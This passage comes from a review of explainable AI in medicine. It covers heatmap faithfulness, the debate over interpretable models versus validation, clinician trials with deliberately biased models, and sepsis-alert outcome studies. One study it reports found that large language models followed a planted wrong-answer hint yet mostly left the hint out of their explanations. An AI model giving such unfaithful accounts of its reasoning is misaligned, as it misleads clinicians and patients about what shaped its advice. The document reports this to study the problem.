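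Heatmaps for false alarms were about as plausible as those for correct flags. At the National Institutes of Health, the measure of heatmap concentration separated the two with an AUC of 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other. The networks' confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66, and adding the heatmap measure to it raised the AUC by at most 0.011 at any of the three sites. In Hanoi, keeping the most confident half of one network's flags cut the share of false alarms from 57 to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it only to 50 percent.

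The measure was crude, since a map centered on the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest. No radiologists looked at the maps, and they might notice things that a single number doesn't reflect. But the result makes sense, because when a network is confident and wrong, the cause is usually something in the chest, which Grad-CAM highlights.

The newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, do worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest x-rays into 256 squares, covered each square in turn, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They compared these changes with heatmaps of the model's attention, the weight it gives each square while it writes. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlations were slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, so the highlighted squares tended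 to matter a little less than the others. On a second set of x-rays, the correlations were close to zero.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the x-ray 99.1 percent of the time. No heatmap could explain those answers, because they hardly depended on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared heatmaps from two ordinary x-ray networks with radiologists' outlines. These heatmaps did clearly better than scrambled maps, so the location tests could be used to identify a good map. All the vision-language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

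### Results for medical answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, and the models answered 86 to 92 percent correctly. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted words from the question to support each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time.

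This does not show that the models ignored the rest of what they quoted. One question describes a baby with silver hair, pale skin and repeated infections. A doctor who used all three clues could still name the disease from two of them. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses steps that matter in combination.

Their other main test gives stronger evidence. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell to between 15 and 27 percent. The hint had clearly changed the answers, yet it almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in only about half of Claude's. Similarly, a doctor might write "I think this is viral" and get back a confident medical argument for a viral infection, with no sign that the doctor's own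 guess produced it.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models, most of them small, on 150 exam questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers then deleted mentions of one concept at a time from the question. The answer changed in 23 percent of cases. In one example, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Deleting mentions of the jaw and palate did not change the model's answer, but deleting mentions of the heart defect did.

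Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept from a case changed correct answers less often (21 percent) than wrong ones (40 percent), and suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the wrong answers were less stable to begin with, so any change to the case could alter them. The models whose answers varied most when the same question was repeated ten times also tended to have high scores on this test. In the newborn example, the score counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that mattered, but the case as printed does not mention it, so it is unclear what the team removed, and the answer may have changed by chance.

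*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that language models' explanations of themselves help predict their behavior. This is compatible with the hint experiment, because an explanation can be informative about most cases and still omit the influence a doctor most needed to know about.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Researchers who distrust added explanations disagree about what should replace them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote discusses two alternatives, which are testing a model until there is good reason to rely on it and building one that people can understand. He regards opacity as a problem if it keeps a model from working on new patients or keeps clinicians from making good decisions with the model.

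Rudin, who helped develop RiskSLIM and FasterRisk, wants readable models for all high-stakes decisions. She argues that they need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful findings such as age or blood pressure, and that reading a model often reveals errors in the data, which helps developers improve the next version. The pneumonia and readmission studies support her on accuracy. The strongest objection is that many medical data are images, waveforms or text. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The knee x-ray model achieved this, but the bird models lost accuracy, so it is still unclear how widely her view holds for images.

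Rudin also argues that an added explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, a hospital could use it instead of the model. If it agrees with the model for 90 percent of patients, it misdescribes the model for the other 10 percent. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions may rely on different variables. Journalists at ProPublica imitated COMPAS, a secret program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, with a model that used race. They concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

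This argument works against explanations that imitate a model, but not against exact Shapley values or counterfactuals, which are true though incomplete. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* goes further and argues that even approximations can help people understand how a system behaves and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether clinicians make better decisions has to be tested by experiment.

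Rudin also argues that people struggle to combine an opaque prediction with facts the model lacks. Ruth's surgeon has looked at the wound. With a four-point score, she knows that the total doesn't include it, but with a secret model she can't tell whether the prediction does. Software that let her change an input and rerun the model would help with the pulse, since she would get the correct 6 percent, but it would not help with the wound if the model has no input for it.

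Rudin offers two policies for discussion. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The second would require companies that sell an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even decision trees need explaining. This is a serious problem for the ban, because companies would argue over which models count as interpretable. It matters less for the reporting rule, since a company could name the method it tried, and a hospital could see whether using that method would lower AUC by 0.002 or 0.08.

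### Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's case for validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of added explanations but do not conclude that models must be readable. They caution against requiring explainability and regard thorough validation as a more direct route to safety. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* argues that a legal duty to explain AI devices would in practice produce added explanations, because many of the devices the FDA has cleared are opaque.

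Their main argument is that a heatmap doesn't show why a network made a particular decision. It may highlight the lower left lung, but the radiologist can't tell whether the network responded to the pneumonia there or to something else in the same place. The radiologist has to rely on intuition, and may assume that the network responded to what a radiologist would have noticed. The Hanoi and Stanford results support this argument, since false alarms came with plausible maps.

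Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly affects images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself, whereas a temperature or a glucose level does. If Ruth's temperature was really 36.8 and the nurse typed 38.6, a chart that puts temperature near the top gives the surgeon a reason to measure it again. For this, the chart only has to rank the findings roughly right.

Defenders of explanations also reply that validation has gaps too. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can be out of date by the time they finish. Explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have caught the asthma error, but an attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk might have.

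The two sides are close on using explanations for auditing. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems. Even Rudin writes that an added explanation would have revealed that an x-ray network relied on the word "portable" printed on the image. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations and follow up on a suspicious pattern with a proper test, which a doctor looking at one patient's heatmap can't do.

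### London's comparison with drugs

London compares opaque models to medicines, as the AMA council later did with acetaminophen. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. London concludes that tested accuracy should take priority over explainability. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes a stronger view, held by Watson and colleagues, that doctors have a duty to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

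The best reply to London's comparison is that doctors trust an unexplained drug because trials measured its effect on patients, while many models are never tested in trials. The comparison therefore supports requiring trials for models too. In the review of 130 AI devices cleared by the FDA, the public summaries of 126 described only studies of existing data. Accuracy on such data is a much weaker standard than the one a drug has to meet. The 1990s neural networks were the most accurate models in the pneumonia project, but they might have led doctors to send asthmatics home.

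Readable models are also adopted without trials, as a defender of London could fairly point out. The studies of 2HELPS2B in Texas, for example, compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the score. Being able to read a score does not show that patients do better with it. But experts can look for dangerous patterns in a readable model before anyone tests it on patients.

Cinà and colleagues think drugs are the wrong comparison. In medicine, some tools already require more understanding than others. Only trained specialists may operate x-ray machines, because operators have to know how the machines can fail. The use of unexplained drugs also doesn't mean that ignorance is desirable, since researchers keep trying to find out how those drugs work.

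Unlike a drug, which is the same substance in every hospital, a model also depends on local equipment, patients and settings for its performance. When Chapagai and colleagues tested one of their networks at Stanford, it still ranked patients well for edema, or fluid in the lungs, with an AUC of 0.83. But it caught only 0.8 percent of the cases with the alarm threshold from the National Institutes of Health, compared with 42 percent before. Showing a heatmap with each alarm would not have helped with the missed cases, because the network raised hardly any alarms. The hospital would have had to test the network on its own patients and reset the threshold.

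## What happens to decisions and patients when clinicians can see the reasoning

Ghassemi, Rudin and their critics disagree about what explanations do for clinicians, and experiments can settle part of that dispute. Researchers have measured effects on clinicians' trust, their decisions and patients' survival, which are easy to confuse. If Ruth's surgeon sees a bar chart beside the sepsis alert, she may trust the alert more. She may also make a better decision about antibiotics, which matters most when the alert is wrong, and Ruth may be less likely to die. Improving one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee improving the next, because a surgeon who trusts a wrong alert more makes a worse decision, and even a correct decision can come too late to help.

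Trust is the easiest of the three to raise and the weakest evidence of safety. The Danish psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed found the model's charts reassuring, but nobody measured whether their decisions improved. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even reliance and accuracy are incomplete measures, because they often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a surgeon may agree with a correct sepsis alert but gain nothing from it because she ordered the antibiotics an hour earlier.

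### A test with deliberately biased models

The best-known experiment on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how a team led by Sarah Jabbour recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest x-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without a model and six with a model's ratings. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used models that the team had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the x-rays.

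Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The sound model raised it by 2.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), or by 4.4 points with heatmaps (2.0 to 6.9). The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5), or by 9.1 points with heatmaps (4.9 to 13.2). Heatmaps reduced the loss by about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2).

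When a model relied on age, the heatmaps hinted at the fault by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. But a clinician had to work out that bright patches over the bones meant the model was responding to age, and that it shouldn't. This would have been much easier with a chart that named "age over 80" as the main reason. The experiment didn't include such a chart, so it provides little evidence about explanations for models that use laboratory values and other named findings.

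Clinicians were randomly assigned to see heatmaps or not, so the study can isolate the heatmaps' effect on these decisions. The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because the confidence interval runs from a small harm to a recovery of more than half the loss. The clinicians were also answering a survey, with no patient at risk and little opportunity to learn how a model behaves. In a hospital, they might check the model's output more carefully, or be busier and check it less.

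The size of the loss in accuracy matters as much as the failure of the heatmaps. Without heatmaps, a biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as a sound one raised it. By those estimates, AI would lower average accuracy if more than one in five cases went to a model this biased.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Comparing doctors who use a model with explanations to doctors who use no model does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. That requires a third condition, in which doctors see the predictions without explanations. The table compares Jabbour's results with those of two other experiments that had all three conditions, one with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans and one with more than 100 dermatologists looking for melanoma.

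| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | With the prediction | With the prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, sound model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |

In each row the explanation added only one or two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The neurosurgeons' results come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies. When an explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time.

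In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues (2024), the software named the features that suggested melanoma, in terms dermatologists use, and marked them on the image. With these explanations, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the software more than when they saw only its prediction, but they were not significantly more accurate.

In an earlier skin lesion experiment, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) compared different forms of help among 302 readers from 41 countries. Showing the model's probability for each possible diagnosis raised accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent. Showing similar pictures with known diagnoses did not improve accuracy. When the researchers made the model favor a wrong diagnosis, it misled readers at every level, including experts.

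Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest x-rays with 220 physicians. Local explanations marked the part of the image behind the advice, while global ones described how the system generally reached its conclusions. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 percent. Marking the image made physicians more likely to accept correct advice but did not help them reject incorrect advice.

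Many treatment decisions, unlike diagnoses, have no right answer. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a simple chart of the findings behind them. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions substantially, but adding the chart did not change them further. The doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not predict whether it had influenced them, so studies that rely on questionnaires may misjudge the effect of explanations.

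The experiment measured influence on doses, so it can't show whether the doctors prescribed better. A later eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues discuss bears more directly on safety. It found that physicians did not look longer at the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which is when they most needed to.

### Direct tests of readable models

Most of these experiments attached an explanation to an opaque model. Few have directly tested models that people can read from the start, and the most careful test was outside medicine. In a series of experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions.

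People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output but no better at deciding when to follow it. When the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers suspected information overload, since people busy reading a formula may not notice that an apartment is unusual.

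The result may not apply to doctors, who know far more about patients than the public knows about bathrooms. But it does show that understanding a model and catching its mistakes are separate abilities. Omar's doctor could follow every line of the pneumonia model's table and still miss that the asthma term is dangerous, especially with six other patients waiting.

There is even less clinical evidence on readable models. Dermatologists who edited a concept bottleneck model's findings were hardly more accurate than those who did not, and hospitals adopted 2HELPS2B without comparing it with an opaque model that gave the same advice. Developers have found faults in additive models by reading them, but this is evidence for a different use, in which someone spends hours looking for errors before the model is used in patient care.

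### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists can follow bad advice even when it comes with no reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

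Language models add a difficulty because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much this misleads physicians with AI training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70 percent did.

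*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which one group received error-free suggestions and the other received some in which the researchers had planted serious errors. The second group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the first, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. Training and the freedom to ignore the software were not enough to prevent this drop. The trial varied whether the advice was right but not whether it came with reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons made the drop worse.

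In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and varied the explanations they saw. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument. Radiologists who saw the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

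This is the most favorable result for explanations among the recent trials, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures don't support that conclusion very well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4 percent of the time. Those who saw the single diagnosis with a few words of text followed it 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. The reasoning therefore seems to have made correct advice more convincing without helping radiologists reject wrong advice.

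Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of the cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step format kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage disappeared when the team kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although that left fewer cases in which the advice could make a difference.

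The ranked list did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63 to 80 percent of the time, even though a list of alternatives resembles the way doctors learn to reason and might be expected to discourage hasty agreement. The wrong diagnoses involved different patients in each format, so the cases may explain some of the difference.

Access to a good model does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports the median scores as 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent, so the physicians who used it must have rejected or overlooked a good deal of correct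 advice. In another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

Doctors may copy less in real consultations than these tests suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for the specialist they were about to see. When the researchers used the specialists' notes to guess who had received the chatbot's reports, they did hardly better than chance. This suggests that specialists did not copy the reports wholesale, but a doctor who adopts one wrong diagnosis in 50 would be hard to detect this way.

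### Two reviews and why the results differ

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about whether explanations help clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues counted 34 imaging studies that explicitly measured decisions, and 23 of them reported an improvement. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

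The choice of comparison accounts for some of the gap. Ud Din and colleagues included studies that compared an explained model with no AI at all. They count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent as a positive result, although 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. The 23 studies therefore show that doctors often do better with explained AI than they did before, but this doesn't establish that the explanation helped.

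The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. The median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Those eight had less encouraging results. In one, 28 clinicians judged breast images, and their accuracy fell as the explanations they saw became more detailed. In another, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing an AI's reading of real patients' chest x-rays with heatmaps.

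Results also depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and each decision is a simple yes or no. If doctors follow 80 percent of its right advice and 30 percent of its wrong advice, they make 64 + 14 = 78 correct decisions. If an explanation then makes all advice more persuasive, so that doctors follow 90 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong, they make 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. A study would report an improvement, but doctors would now follow wrong advice for 8 patients instead of 6.

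If the model were right about only 40 of the 100 patients, the same explanation would lower correct decisions from 74 to 72. Researchers will therefore tend to find that explanations do harm if they plant many errors and that they help if the model is accurate, even if the explanation affects doctors in exactly the same way. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues more generally that average gains can hide rare but severe failures.

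The reviews found little evidence that explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether they do, and only two of those found that they did. In one of the other four, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86 percent of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. They also found two in which clinicians trusted an AI less after seeing its explanation for a wrong answer, so explanations can work as intended.

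These cases probably differ in whether the explanation changes when the model is wrong, in a way that a clinician can check quickly. The heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues tested did not change in this way, while a chart that lists Ruth's temperature at least gives the surgeon something to measure again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify.

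Ud Din and colleagues think the type of explanation matters most, and that examples and clinical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. The evidence for this is thin. The strongest study of examples had 118 non-expert participants and mainly measured trust and satisfaction. The two studies in which examples or contrasting arguments reduced over-reliance had only 16 and 10 readers. Tschandl and colleagues' much larger experiment found no benefit from showing similar pictures.

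Jackson and colleagues found that experts tended to accept AI advice less often than other clinicians, though not in every study. This helps experts avoid following wrong advice, but it also leads them to reject some correct advice. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a similar pattern outside medicine, from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone but, on average, slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A hospital that adds a doctor to check a model therefore can't assume that the pair will outperform the model.

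None of this evidence supports the FDA's premise that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will avoid relying on it too much. In most of the experiments, clinicians made little use of the opportunity to review it.

### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to ask for the clinician's judgment before showing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 physicians and a customized version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that was not significant (−1.7 to 7.6 points). Both groups did better than physicians with ordinary resources, who scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

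The reason may be that the physicians influenced the AI. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which was supposed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI had gone first. This resembles the hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, in which a suggested answer changed the models' output. A hospital could avoid this influence by recording the physician's opinion without giving it to the AI.

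Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately include errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether assessing a case first protects doctors from bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly with 199 members of the public, whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait, or click to see the AI's answer than when they saw it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, and clinicians who get many alerts a day would probably object more.

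Showing the model's uncertainty is another remedy, and Chapagai and colleagues' results favor it over heatmaps. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of its effect on clinicians. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the AI's stated certainty was high, possibly because doctors stopped checking. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not less experienced doctors.

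The clearest measured success so far comes from Qazi's team, which tried to reduce the over-reliance it had found. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models and a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

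The gain is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The experiment tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The light also depends on the other three models detecting the error. They may be better at detecting mistakes that researchers planted in a correct answer than mistakes that all language models tend to make. Still, the light showed physicians where to look without explaining how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

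Designers can also change how software words its advice. Adam and colleagues (2022) had 438 clinicians decide whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. The clinicians' decisions became biased against Black and Muslim people when a biased model told them what to do, but not when the same model only flagged a risk of violence. Jackson and colleagues cite this as evidence that people are more likely to agree with instructions than with neutral information. The wording is easy to change, but a neutral flag will also persuade fewer people when the model is right.

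Another design asks doctors to compare alternatives instead of approving an answer, either by presenting the case for and against each diagnosis or by showing similar past cases before the doctor decides. The two small studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a safety benefit each tested one of these versions. Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent in the study that showed similar cases. The approach is sensible and deserves a larger trial.

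### What happened to patients

Experiments with written cases cannot show whether patients live longer. The best evidence on survival comes from systems that warn hospital staff about sepsis or other deterioration. These systems differ in how much of their reasoning staff can see.

TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, lets the doctor or nurse open a page with the findings behind an alert and then confirm or dismiss the alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before anyone had ordered antibiotics, the adjusted in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did.

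The TREWS study compared quick responses with slow ones among patients who all had an alert, and every clinician could see the same page. It therefore doesn't show how much TREWS or its explanations contributed. Clinicians may have responded fastest when sepsis was obvious or the ward was quiet, and either could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but medical records don't include everything a doctor notices.

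Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospitals that uses a deep neural network, took nearly the opposite approach. Its developers decided not to explain individual predictions. A nurse trained for the role watches a screen that sorts emergency patients by color, reviews the charts of those at high risk, and phones the doctor. Staff also received a one-page label, similar to a model card, describing what the model was for, how it had performed and when not to use it. Duke has credited the system with better sepsis care and fewer deaths, but this is based on comparisons with earlier periods, when other things were different too.

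Bedside staff at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California were shown even less. The model there predicts deterioration within 12 hours, and its alerts go to nurses in a remote center, who review the record and call the hospital if they are concerned. Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals where the system was not yet running. Deaths within 30 days were 16 percent lower, in relative terms, where the system was running. The staggered rollout makes this a stronger comparison than a simple before-and-after study, but patients were not randomly assigned.

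CONCERN has the strongest evidence. It predicts deterioration largely from how nurses keep records, because worried nurses do things like measure vital signs more often than required or add comments at night. Epic's first sepsis model also depended on clinicians' suspicions, but CONCERN is designed to use them, so that a nurse's worry reaches the rest of the team. Staff see a green, yellow or red marker beside each patient's name and can open a page with the trend and the factors behind it.

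In a trial covering about 60,000 hospital stays, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue usual care. In the units with CONCERN, the risk of death at any given time was 36 percent lower and patients went home sooner. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25 percent, perhaps because staff recognized deterioration earlier. The trial is good evidence for the system as a whole, but no group saw the colored marker without the page of factors, so we can't tell how much the page contributed, if at all.

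A large trial of a language model had a less encouraging result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed, showed a green, yellow or red signal, and offered written advice that they could accept or ignore.

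Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but this difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers judged the assisted officers' diagnoses and treatment plans to be better, but the trial did not show that patients had better outcomes.

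The Kenyan trial also suggests that laboratory studies may focus too much on over-reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated the advice in 92 percent of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of the cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The panel considered 72 percent of their decisions about the advice unjustified. Although the officers could see written reasons for the advice, the main problem seems to have been that they relied on it too little.

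TREWS and CONCERN show users some of their reasoning, while Sepsis Watch and Kaiser's system show the bedside doctor almost none. Researchers have linked all four to better care or fewer deaths, which suggests that patients can benefit even when clinicians see little of a model's reasoning. Showing the reasoning may still help, but we can't tell from this comparison because the systems also differed in their patients, their accuracy and the number of staff who responded to them. In two of the four, a nurse was assigned to review each warning, and that may matter more than what the system displays.

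None of these studies isolates the effect of transparency on patients. A trial to do that would give every hospital unit the same model and alerts, but show the reasons in only half the units. If explanations lowered the death rate among patients with sepsis from 15 to 14 percent, the trial would need about 19,000 such patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole units rather than individual patients. The TREWS study, at five hospitals, included fewer than 7,000 patients with sepsis.
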